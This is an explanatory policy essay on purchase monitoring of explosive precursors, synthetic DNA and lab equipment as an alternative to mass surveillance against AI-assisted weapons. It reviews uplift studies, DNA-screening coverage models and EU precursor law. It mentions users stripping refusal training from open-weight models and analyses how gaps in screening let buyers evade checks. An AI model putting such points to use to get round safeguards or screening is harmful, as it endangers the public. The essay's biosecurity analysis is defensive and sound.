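# Purchase monitoring as an alternative to mass surveillance against AI-assisted weapons

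## Why offline AI models raise the question of watching purchases

Purchase monitoring means checking, recording or reporting sales of selected goods and services. Here, it is meant to help sellers notice people who are gathering the means to make a weapon and alert the police. Governments have long monitored sales of ingredients for explosives and illegal drugs. People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) took up the idea more recently because AI models can now explain much of the science behind biological and chemical weapons, and many capable models run on private computers, where no company can observe what anyone asks them.

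Purchase monitoring is a possible alternative to mass surveillance, the collection of data on a whole population without prior suspicion of the people in it. If dangerous knowledge becomes available to anyone with a computer, and nobody can tell who is asking for it, a government might conclude that it has to watch everybody. Supporters of purchase monitoring think there is a narrower option, because a weapon-maker also needs materials, and most of those come from a seller. Whether checks on sellers would find such a person, and how much privacy everyone else would lose, are largely empirical questions. Older controls on chemicals, drugs and money offer some evidence on both.

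### What changes when a model runs offline

Most people use AI as a service, sending their questions to a model such as ChatGPT or Claude that runs on the company's servers. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, says this arrangement lets the company see the questions, flag suspicious patterns, put filters around the model, and keep users from retraining it to remove its safeguards. A company that notices a customer working towards a weapon can also close the account and hand its records to the police.

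An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Local use means running such a model on one's own hardware, where no provider sees the questions or answers, keeps a log that an investigator could request, or has an account to close. Developers usually train open models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove that training. According to the explainer, refusal training teaches a model not to use certain knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights.

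A developer also cannot take back a release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that people can copy and redistribute published weights indefinitely. Licence terms that forbid misuse do little to prevent it, because the developer has no practical way to enforce them against someone it cannot identify.

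Many people use open-weight models through a cloud host, which can keep logs much as a closed provider does, so their use can still be observed. People who run models locally overwhelmingly do so for innocent reasons. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), for example, describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. Downloading a model is therefore very weak evidence of bad intent, which is one reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

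The best AI models a person can run offline are months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several flagship open models released since 2024 were two to six months behind the best closed models when they came out.

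Other measurements give similar gaps. Mozilla cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, finds a longer lag in that field. None of these figures is for biology or chemistry, where the gap could be shorter or longer. But if they are roughly right, a safeguard that exists only on a company's servers restricts access to a given level of capability for less than a year. After that, someone with a powerful enough computer can run a model with the same capability and no safeguard.

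### Does AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

The case for any new measure depends on uplift, which is how much an AI model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with having no model. Researchers have studied uplift most in biology, because a contagious pathogen could kill far more people than its maker could reach directly.

The models have already passed human experts on written tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Answering questions is different from doing laboratory work, and a group called Active Site set out to measure the difference.

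*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. A random half had only the internet. The rest also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The preregistered outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

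The results for single tasks look a little better for AI. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and its members tended to get further through each procedure even when they did not finish. A statistical model fitted afterwards to all the tasks together estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but with a wide 95% interval, from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

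The headline result does not show that AI is no help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The researchers also provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stockroom, and left the acquisition of materials out of the study. Purchase checks operate at that stage, and the trial did not measure how much AI would help a novice get through it or how many would give up there.

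Tasks done at a computer show a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems and found that the AI users were 4.16 times as accurate. One natural explanation for the contrast is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only through hands-on work. If tacit knowledge fully explained the contrast, better models would change little.

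A reanalysis of the Active Site trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that poor hands-on skill explains only part of the failure. It draws on the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the harder tasks. The original coding implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen suitable materials and that 12 of them succeeded, which made it look as if most had failed at the hands-on work. On the new count, only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Many of the other failures began with wrong choices, and the AI's advice on those choices was often unhelpful or mistaken. The 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

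The newest published assessment points to high performance that has changed little since the previous model. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio on 2 December 2026, gives OpenAI's latest flagship about 61% on a virology test where the expert baseline is 21.6%. That is about three points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model did slightly better on some other biology tests and somewhat worse on others, and SecureBio describes "mixed changes" with no distinct step up. These scores come from a version with some safeguards off. With the public product's safeguards on, the model refused every request in a test about defeating the checks on DNA orders. Those safeguards would not apply to a person running an open model offline.

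The best models still do some things badly. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked each time which experiment should come next. The top agents met about two in five of the grading criteria. But a one-sentence hint often helped, so the agents may lack judgement more than knowledge, and it is hard to say how long this limitation will last.

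The trial tested closed models from the summer of 2025. By Raschka's measure, the best open model in December 2026 equals a closed model from about the start of September 2026. An offline user can therefore now run a model equivalent to closed models roughly a year newer than those the novices had, so the 2025 result can't be assumed to be an upper limit on uplift. It is also unclear how uplift in a laboratory translates into attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a future finding of fivefold uplift would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because they think laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles.

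### The argument for watching everyone

The best-known argument for pervasive surveillance predates these models. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom argues that humanity has no way to put a ball back once it has been drawn.

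The central thought experiment supposes that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Very few people want to destroy a city, but among billions there are some, and cities would not last long if each of them could do it at home. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output that lasts more than a decade.

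Preventing attacks with a weapon that individuals could build at home seems to require mass surveillance. Halting technological progress everywhere looks infeasible, and changing human motives so thoroughly that no would-be destroyer remains looks no easier. That leaves preventive policing good enough to stop almost every attempt, and if the preparations look like ordinary domestic life, the police would have to observe it. Bostrom illustrates this with a device that everybody wears at all times, whose cameras and microphones feed software that alerts human officers. He does not claim to know that such a weapon exists, and he acknowledges that surveillance on this scale would bring serious dangers of its own, including despotism.

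Offline AI appears to bring the world somewhat closer to this scenario, since it spreads expertise and leaves no record of who has received it. But ordinary policing fails against the imagined bomb because its ingredients, including the glass and the battery, are in every house. An AI model does not make the ingredients of a real weapon equally common.

### The case for governing physical inputs

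An AI model can provide instructions, corrections and encouragement, but the user still has to obtain chemicals, genetic material or apparatus. Controls on those things work the same way whether the model is open or closed, whether its safeguards hold or fail, and whether the knowledge came from an AI, a textbook or a trained accomplice. The best inputs to control are chokepoints, which most routes to a weapon require and few sellers supply.

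AI progress itself makes the reply somewhat stronger. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a policy paper on open models and biosecurity, notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and motivation when it tried to weaponise anthrax in 1993, but failed because it lacked expertise. If AI now erodes that barrier, the need to obtain materials provides a larger share of whatever protection remains.

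The most systematic search for chokepoints in biology comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes an assessment of more than 200 points at which someone could intervene on the way to a biological weapon, from pipettes to safety cabinets. Synthetic DNA came out ahead of all the others. Nearly every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen needs it, an order gives some indication of what the customer is making, and only about 200 companies, most of them in a handful of countries, supply the longer pieces. Because the assessment found that one input is a good chokepoint, it would be wrong to cite it as support for watching laboratory purchases in general.

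IFP presents purchase controls, such as checks on DNA orders, as a stopgap. Vaccines, protective equipment and other defences would be the lasting answer, but they take years to develop and distribute. Even in the Covid-19 pandemic, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate vaccine coverage.

People who favour chokepoints over mass surveillance generally attach two conditions. The dangerous activity must still depend on inputs that a person has to get from somebody else and that stand out from ordinary trade. The work must also take long enough after the purchase for someone to notice, decide and act. A project that needs weeks of laboratory work leaves time for an investigation. If a future technology let one person cause a catastrophe in an afternoon with household goods, even a perfect record of sales would not prevent it, and Bostrom's argument would again apply in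 full. Many supporters of chokepoints concede this and limit their claim to the weapons that seem feasible in the near term.

Purchase records also help only if someone examines them and can act on what they find. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* describes an illegal laboratory that officials discovered in Reedley, California, with thousands of vials of biological material. Officials knew of possible links to Las Vegas from 2023, but police and the FBI did not raid a second site there until January 2026, after a separate tip. Whatever the two laboratories were for, somebody had stocked them with refrigerators and equipment for years without triggering an effective response. Even if a seller reports a purchase, the report is of little use when the office receiving it has no one to follow it up. Examiners must also pick out the rare dangerous buyer from a very large number of harmless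 ones.

### The rival answer: restricting the release of weights

Another response is to keep the most capable models from becoming downloadable. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers publish weights only with credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. They observe that one company can now judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely releases a comparable one with minimal evaluation.

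Restricting the release of open models acts before anyone has the capability. It also covers harms such as cyberattacks, which involve no telltale purchase and so escape checks on chemicals or DNA. But restriction cannot affect weights people have already downloaded, and it needs cooperation from the countries where the developers are. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* stresses that the best open models are Chinese, which leaves the United States with limited means of preventing their publication. The paper's main options for Washington apply only if open models are found to pose an unacceptable risk. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

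Open models also have substantive benefits. Outside researchers, including those who study AI safety, can examine and modify a model far more freely when they have its weights. Restricting every strong model to a few companies and governments would also concentrate a good deal of power in their hands. Some people who take the biological risk seriously still think these benefits outweigh it at current capability levels, though they tend to expect the balance to shift as models improve.

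Developers could also keep the most dangerous knowledge out of a model before publishing its weights. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers removed biorisk material from the training data of fairly small models. The models kept their general abilities but scored near chance on biorisk questions. Even after further training on the missing subject, they scored well below the unfiltered versions. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Filtering seems worth doing anyway, since it adds less than 1% to training computation, but nothing obliges every developer to do it.

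Restricting weights and watching purchases are compatible, and there is a reasonable case for both. Restricting weights works only if every developer of a sufficiently capable model does it, because a single release defeats it. Purchase checks depend on the sellers of a particular input, and they can still do some good when a few sellers do not take part.

### What a purchase check can do

That last claim depends on how a check works. The most obvious function is denial, where the seller refuses the order. A refused buyer can try another shop, so if denial were the only function, any gap in the system would seem to defeat it. IFP argues that deterrence and reporting matter at least as much. Deterrence keeps people from ordering at all, because they fear that the order would expose them. Reporting, which IFP calls monitoring, passes the suspicious order and the buyer's identity to the authorities,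 so an investigation can start even if the attempt fails, or if it succeeds and someone reviews the order later.

IFP gives the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, even though fewer than 2% of cars carried one, because thieves could not tell which cars had it. The comparison is helpful but probably overstates how well purchase checks would work. A professional car thief steals repeatedly and eventually takes a car with a transmitter, whereas a weapon-maker may need only a few successful orders. Someone prepared to die in an attack may also care less about being arrested afterwards, though they still have a reason to avoid arrest beforehand.

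How well a check performs these functions depends on the product, and proposals for monitoring weapon-makers concern four kinds of purchase. Chemicals have been controlled the longest. The relevant ones are precursors, which have lawful uses but can also be turned into an explosive, drug or poison, and their lawful buyers vastly outnumber the others. Synthetic DNA has fewer and more specialised buyers, and the seller can check the sequence for signs of danger. Laboratory equipment is reusable and serves almost any purpose, so a sale is weak evidence of intent. Computing power, whether bought as chips or rented as time in a data centre, differs from the other three because it is an input to the AI and not to the weapon. A record of buyers might show who can run a powerful model at home, but not what they asked it.

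## How many dangerous buyers a check can find

A check on purchases can miss a dangerous buyer or flag a harmless one. Its detection rate is the share of dangerous buyers it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless buyers it flags. Even if a check sounds accurate, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, its usefulness depends largely on the base rate, which is the share of dangerous people in the group it covers.

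### Rare buyers and false alarms

Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Then:

share of flagged people who are dangerous = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The share of flags that are correct is the number of dangerous people the check flags divided by the total number of people it flags. When dangerous people are very rare, nearly everyone flagged is harmless. Halving the false-positive rate then roughly doubles the share of flags that are correct, while raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% increases it by only a quarter.

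Suppose that five people in a country of 300 million are trying to make a weapon. The authorities could apply the check to all residents, the million people who buy a common product, or the 20,000 who buy a specialised one. Assume for now that all five are in all three groups.

| Group under the check | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Dangerous share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
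| 300 million residents | 4 | about 3 million | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1 million buyers | 4 | about 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 20,000 buyers | 4 | about 200 | 1 in 51 |

The check finds four of the five in every case, but the amount of work differs. If an investigator needs an hour to clear each harmless person flagged, the smallest group would take one investigator about five weeks. The million buyers would take five or six investigators a year, and the whole population would take about 1,700 investigators a year. A check on all residents would need a false-positive rate of about one in 1.5 million to produce only 200 false alarms, and it is hard to see how anyone could infer intentions from ordinary behaviour that accurately.

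Most people never buy specialised inputs, so purchase monitoring excludes almost everyone from suspicion before any check begins. This is a reason to prefer it to mass surveillance even for someone who puts no value on privacy.

However, a narrow check can't find dangerous people who don't buy the specialised product. If only three of the five buy it, because the others already have what they need or are using a different method, a check that detects 80% of dangerous buyers will flag 2.4 people on average, or 48% of the five. Claims about a check's accuracy usually describe the people who pass through it, but the share of all dangerous people it finds matters more for public safety.

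A seller could also follow up on a flag before anyone investigates, by asking what the order is for and confirming the answer with the customer's employer. If this clears 95% of the harmless people flagged and wrongly clears 10% of the dangerous ones, false alarms among a million buyers fall from 10,000 to 500, while the expected number of dangerous people still under suspicion falls only from 4 to 3.6. The gain depends on the follow-up using different information from the original check, since asking the same question twice would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

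Whether the false-positive rate is per buyer or per order also matters. A laboratory that places 50 orders a year, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has a 39% chance of at least one that year. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, so a few groups with unusual but lawful work face repeated questions and most customers face none.

All of these rates are hard to estimate for real weapon-makers. IFP notes that no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. In a typical year, synthetic DNA may well have no dangerous buyers, in which case every flag is a false alarm. Estimates of the detection rate have to come from staged orders, and the people who stage them may not behave as an attacker would.

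### Coverage and repeated attempts

So far the check has applied to every sale, but some sellers do not check. Coverage is the share of sellers that do. Suppose that 80% of sellers check their orders, that their checks catch 90% of dangerous ones, and that a dangerous buyer picks a seller at random. The chance of getting caught is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, so 28% of single attempts succeed. Of those 28 percentage points, 20 come from sellers that do not check and 8 from checks that miss a dangerous order.

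These numbers are close to what advocates of DNA screening hope to achieve. By 2030, IFP wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry meets both goals, roughly a quarter of single attempts could still get through.

A refused buyer can also try again. Let r be the probability that a catch stops the buyer for good, either because the police intervene or because the buyer gives up. Otherwise the buyer makes another attempt with the same chances as before. The probability of eventual success, S, is then the chance of succeeding now plus the chance of getting caught, remaining free and succeeding later:

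S = 0.28 + 0.72 × (1 − r) × S

which rearranges to

S = 0.28 / (1 − 0.72 × (1 − r))

If r is 0, S is 100%. Refusals only delay a persistent buyer, who gets through after three or four attempts on average. If r is 0.5, the chance of eventual success falls to 44%, and if r is 0.9, it falls to 30%, barely above the chance for a single attempt.

Follow-up on reports therefore matters as much as refusal. If r is 0.5 and sellers improved their checks to catch 99% of dangerous orders instead of 90%, eventual success would fall from 44% to 34%. Raising r to 0.9 without changing the checks would lower it slightly more. If nobody follows up, better checks make no difference to a buyer with unlimited patience, as long as some chance of success remains.

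A value of 0.5 for r is not especially pessimistic. The seller has to report the order, someone has to read the report and take it seriously, and the police have to find the buyer in time. If each of these three steps succeeds 80% of the time, r is about 0.51, not counting buyers who give up.

False alarms make this worse. If an office receives the 10,000 false reports in the example above, has the staff to examine only 2,000, and has no good way to choose among them, it will examine a dangerous buyer's report only one time in five. With r at 0.2, eventual success is 66%. Making a check more sensitive can therefore backfire if the extra reports keep staff from investigating those about dangerous buyers.

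The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, whose staff wrote the IFP essay, has moved further towards this view. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) calls relaying signs of misuse to the police an "increasingly crucial complement" to refusals and access controls, and says that Sentinel Bio wants to develop ways to do this. In November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy that takes a similar approach and should help with the first link in the chain. The screening services that suppliers use will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026).

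The formula simplifies in at least two ways. It treats each attempt as independent, although a refused buyer learns something about the seller and may choose better next time. It also leaves out what sellers could learn by sharing information. IFP suggests a shared credential system, in which a researcher would prove their legitimacy once and use the result with every supplier. Such a system could also reveal suspicious patterns that no seller would notice alone, such as the same person being refused by four different sellers before trying a fifth.

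### The Sentinel Bio model

Sentinel Bio modeled the same problem in more detail with Rocco Casagrande, a biotechnologist who has spent more than 25 years working to prevent biological misuse. The 2025 model, which IFP describes in an appendix, is a Markov chain, which moves an imaginary buyer from one situation to the next with a set probability for each move.

Before any order is placed, the buyer may drop the plan out of fear or the police may intervene. A buyer who goes ahead chooses a seller, and gets the DNA if that seller does not screen, whether the buyer knew this or chose the seller by luck, or if screening misses the order. If screening catches the order, the seller may report the buyer to the police. A buyer who is still free and willing then tries again. The formula above is a simpler version of this process in which no buyer is afraid to start and no buyer can tell the sellers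 apart.

Sentinel Bio's main result is that patchy screening gives almost no protection. Going from 10% to 20% coverage hardly affects a determined buyer. Protection improves rapidly once coverage passes 50–60% and becomes substantial at about 70–80%. The 80% goal comes from this result, though IFP calls that figure "more of a target than a threshold". IFP expects 75% coverage to be far better than 30%, and 85% to be better still, though some risk remains even at 90%.

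The simple formula helps explain this pattern. The table shows the probability of eventual success for different levels of coverage and values of r when checks catch 90% of dangerous orders.

| Coverage | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 92% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 53% | 18% | 11% |

When a caught buyer almost always gets another try (r = 0.1), the first 50 points of coverage reduce the buyer's chance of success by only 8 points, and the last 20 reduce it by 27. That resembles Sentinel Bio's curve. When a catch nearly always ends the attempt (r = 0.9), each increase in coverage reduces success by about the same amount. So the claim that patchy screening is nearly worthless seems to depend on weak follow-up, or on buyers who can easily find the gaps.

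IFP uses the result to argue that gradual voluntary adoption will not deliver real security and that governments need to make screening mandatory. There are other good reasons for a mandate, but if the police acted reliably on reports, increases in voluntary screening while coverage is low would be worth more than the model implies.

The general shape of the curve is fairly believable, since a much cruder calculation also produces it. The exact levels deserve less confidence because the inputs are judgements. There is no record of people trying to buy DNA for a pandemic weapon that could be used to estimate how often they lose their nerve or try again. Sentinel Bio shares the model only on request, which limits how many people can test other assumptions. It also has a stake in the subject because it funds screening projects, which is a reason to examine the inputs but not to dismiss the result.

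IFP's 80% goal counts companies, but a dangerous buyer does not choose among companies at random. Protection would be higher than the formula implies if the unscreened fifth were expensive firms with long waiting lists, and lower if they were the quickest and cheapest. The published risk curve also covers only mail orders of gene-length DNA. Monrad and colleagues now say that, because of technical advances, screening those orders is not enough by itself, so high coverage there would no longer mean high coverage of the routes to a weapon.

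### What hidden car transmitters show

IFP's evidence that partial coverage can deter people comes from LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. The original study, Ayres and Levitt's *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), distinguishes visible protection such as a deadbolt, which may send the burglar next door, from hidden protection, which may also protect the neighbours because the criminal can't tell who has it. A thief is no less likely to target a car with LoJack than the car beside it, so any fall in thefts benefits the whole area.

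Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in central cities after LoJack arrived and less steeply in the rest of the state, with no appreciable change in other crimes. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of their working paper, puts the effect in central cities at one fewer theft each year for every three transmitters. Thieves may have taken notice because, according to the same summary, police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had a transmitter, against roughly 60% of stolen cars overall, and the arrest rate was three times as high. In Los Angeles alone, the signals helped break up 53 "chop shops", where criminals dismantle stolen cars for parts.

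The chop shops help explain how so few transmitters could have had such a large effect. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) models a shop that faces an independent chance of discovery with every car it handles, so its risk accumulates. If 2% of stolen cars led the police to whoever had them, a shop that took in 50 would have a 64% chance of being discovered. The chance would be 2% for a person who needed one car and about 6% for a person who needed three.

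A weapon-maker's risk is closer to the last two figures, so the LoJack finding that protecting under 2% of targets can be enough does not apply. Sentinel Bio's own model also shows little benefit from DNA screening at ten times that coverage. A more modest point may still apply, that people who can't tell which targets are protected will treat every target as somewhat risky.

Part of the LoJack effect would return if a project required several monitored purchases. If each purchase had a 72% chance of being flagged, a buyer who had to make three would have a 98% chance of being flagged at least once. That assumes the three outcomes are independent, which is optimistic, because whatever let the first order through may well let the others through too. Still, the higher chance of detection is a reason to monitor more than one input where the checks are cheap, and to collect the reports in one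 place.

Missing a dangerous buyer can also do far more harm than missing a car thief. A city that halves its car thefts has done very well and can tolerate the rest. Halving the chance of an engineered pandemic would be worth a great deal, but the remaining risk would still be intolerable. Deterrence by uncertainty therefore works better as one layer of protection than as most of it.

In the car study, Ayres and Levitt also estimated that owners who installed LoJack received less than 10% of its total benefit to society, so too few people bought it. A DNA company that screens is in a similar position. It pays for the checks, its competitors can undercut it, and the benefit goes to everyone. This part of the analogy holds up well, and it supports making screening a legal requirement, whatever one thinks about deterrence.

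### Should buyers know which sellers check?

Based on the LoJack comparison, IFP recommends what it calls strategic ambiguity, meaning that a dangerous buyer should not be able to work out which sellers screen. It therefore opposes public lists of companies that do. Such information could greatly help a buyer. If half of the time a buyer can identify a seller that doesn't screen, and otherwise chooses at random, 80% coverage gives no more protection than 40% would against a buyer who always chooses at random. With r at 0.5, the buyer's chance of eventually succeeding rises from 44% to 78%.

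Ford's use of LoJack in Mexico came close to a test of the opposite policy. Ford installed LoJack in particular models in four states, and its dealers advertised this, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Using insurers' records of individual thefts, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. In states without LoJack, there were about 22 more thefts of the same models a year. This displacement of thefts to other targets cancelled about 18% of the gain.

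That result is more encouraging for public lists than the theory would lead us to expect, since more than four-fifths of the benefit remained even though everyone knew where the protection was. But car thieves could not easily switch targets. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift to other models, which is consistent with thieves supplying parts for specific vehicles, and stealing the same model elsewhere meant working in another state. A buyer of chemicals or DNA who avoids one supplier can often order an equivalent product by post from another, so displacement would probably be much higher.

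A finding in the 2008 version of the study supports ambiguity more directly. All of the Ford cars in the programme had an active LoJack service when new, but only about 40% still did after three years, presumably because many owners did not pay to renew it. The deterrent effect stayed roughly constant despite this decline, and thieves could recognise the model but not tell whether the owner had renewed.

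Ambiguity would hide information that lawful customers often need. The United States' 2024 screening framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that had declared their compliance, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) maintained a public, continuously updated list of these suppliers. The declarations did not strictly have to be public, because a company could instead send its declaration privately to the customer and the funding agency, according to the centre's guide for suppliers, *Providers* (2025). The policy of November 2026 raises the same problem. NTI says that federally funded buyers will have to use certified "Adherent Suppliers", and it is hard to see how every grant-holding laboratory in the country could know which suppliers are certified without the information becoming more or less public.

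Visible certification can also raise coverage. IFP itself reports that at least one German supplier adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. A strict policy of silence would have removed that incentive, because customers could not have found out that the supplier screened. While coverage is low, the incentive may matter more than the secrecy.

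Requiring every seller in a country to screen would remove much of the conflict. A dangerous buyer would then learn very little from a list of companies that screen, and would still not know which ones do it badly. That information is worth keeping secret, and IFP says researchers have withheld several studies of screening failures partly for this reason. However, the same secrecy keeps customers, legislators and competing companies from knowing whether the system works. Independent auditors, which IFP also wants, could publish the overall share of sellers that pass each year and give the names only to the regulator.

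## Controls on chemicals used in explosives

Controls on explosives precursors are probably the closest existing equivalent to the purchase checks now proposed for AI-assisted weapons. Bomb-making instructions have circulated online for years, so governments can't keep the knowledge from someone who wants it and have to do more to control the materials. Offline AI may create the same problem for other weapons.

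The *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018), in which the European Commission proposed stricter rules, attributes the vast majority of victims of terrorist attacks in the EU in recent decades to homemade explosives. The ingredients are hard to control because many are in ordinary household products, all sorts of businesses sell them, and almost everyone who buys them is harmless. If checks work even for these products, that is encouraging for more specialised ones, but a failure may be due to how common these products are.

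The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which has applied since February 2021. It replaced a weaker law from 2013.

### What sellers have to do

As adopted, the regulation lists nine restricted chemicals, which members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use above a set strength. It also lists nine reportable chemicals, which anyone may buy. Sellers must report suspicious purchases of either kind.

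Whether a buyer counts as a member of the public depends on the purpose of the purchase. A professional user is a person, company or public body with a demonstrable need for the chemical in its trade, business or profession. Farming counts as professional use, even part-time on a small plot, but a farmer who wants the same chemical for a hobby is a member of the public.

Countries may license members of the public to buy four of the nine restricted chemicals. The licensing authority must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker or different product would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether the applicant has criminal convictions anywhere in the Union. It must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to doubt that the purpose is legitimate. A licence lasts three years at most, and a refused applicant can appeal.

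Licensing moves the main check from a shop assistant, who can't look up criminal records, to an authority that can and that has time to consider the application. Even so, most EU countries have decided against it. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists a prohibition in 16 of the 27 member states and a licensing system in eight, and does not specify what the other three chose. Around 2018, only 12 of the then 28 members banned public access to every restricted chemical.

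Banning sales to ordinary consumers makes a chemical harder to get and suspicious purchases easier to detect. The remaining buyers are a smaller group with recognisable reasons to buy, so an attempt by anyone else stands out. Checking 20,000 specialised buyers has the same advantage over checking a million.

A know-your-customer rule requires sellers to verify who a business customer is and whether the purchase makes sense. If a landscaping company orders a restricted chemical for the first time, for example, the seller must ask for the representative's proof of identity, the company's name, address, line of business and registration number, and a statement of the chemical's intended use. The seller must then judge whether that use fits the business. For the next year, the seller need not repeat these questions unless an order differs significantly from earlier ones.

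The seller must keep this information for 18 months and show it to inspectors or police on request. The retention period is long because someone may make a bomb well after buying the ingredients. The regulation does not create a central register of buyers, which helps protect their privacy. The records mainly help police trace a suspect's purchases or find out after an attack where the materials came from. They do little to help police identify a suspect in the first place.

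Online marketplaces, which connect buyers with independent sellers, have lighter duties. They don't have to verify customers' identities themselves, but they must tell their sellers about the rules and help them comply, for example by providing tools to check licences. They must also have reasonable procedures for detecting suspicious transactions, and report those they detect. The preamble to the European Union regulation says that these duties should not amount to general monitoring, and that a marketplace with reasonable procedures should not be liable for a transaction it misses. This limits monitoring to sales of listed chemicals, which is the main difference between this approach and mass surveillance. It also means that a marketplace can comply fully and still miss some dangerous buyers.

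### Reports to the authorities

A suspicious transaction report is a seller's notice to the authorities about an unusual customer or purchase. Under the regulation, a transaction is suspicious if there are reasonable grounds to think that someone intends to use the chemical to make explosives illegally. The regulation gives five signs of a suspicious transaction. The customer may seem unclear about the intended use, seem unfamiliar with it or unable to explain it plausibly, want to buy something that would be unusual for lawful use, refuse to prove their identity or status, or insist on an unusual payment method.

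Two of these signs are forms of ignorance. An AI model could inform buyers better, so sellers may see those two signs less often. That would lower the detection rate even if the law and the care sellers take in applying it stayed the same.

The seller must report a suspicious purchase or attempted purchase within 24 hours of judging it suspicious, and may refuse the sale but must still report it. Putting reporting ahead of refusal is sensible, since a refusal alone only delays a persistent buyer.

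Each country must run at least one contact point available day and night. The European Commission lists police units in most countries, a counter-terrorism intelligence centre in Spain, and 16 separate state police offices in Germany. A local office may know its area better, but it is less likely to notice that a customer has raised suspicion elsewhere. Around 2018, national contact points did not systematically share information relevant to other countries. But the newer regulation requires the Commission to provide guidelines on how to share it.

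Businesses must also report significant thefts and disappearances of listed chemicals within 24 hours. This partly covers people who never make a purchase.

### Why registering buyers was not enough

The 2013 law also let countries choose a registration system instead of a ban or licensing. Members of the public could then buy certain restricted chemicals as long as the seller recorded the sale. This is the mildest form of purchase monitoring because it inconveniences lawful customers very little. It assumes that a dangerous person will not want to leave a name.

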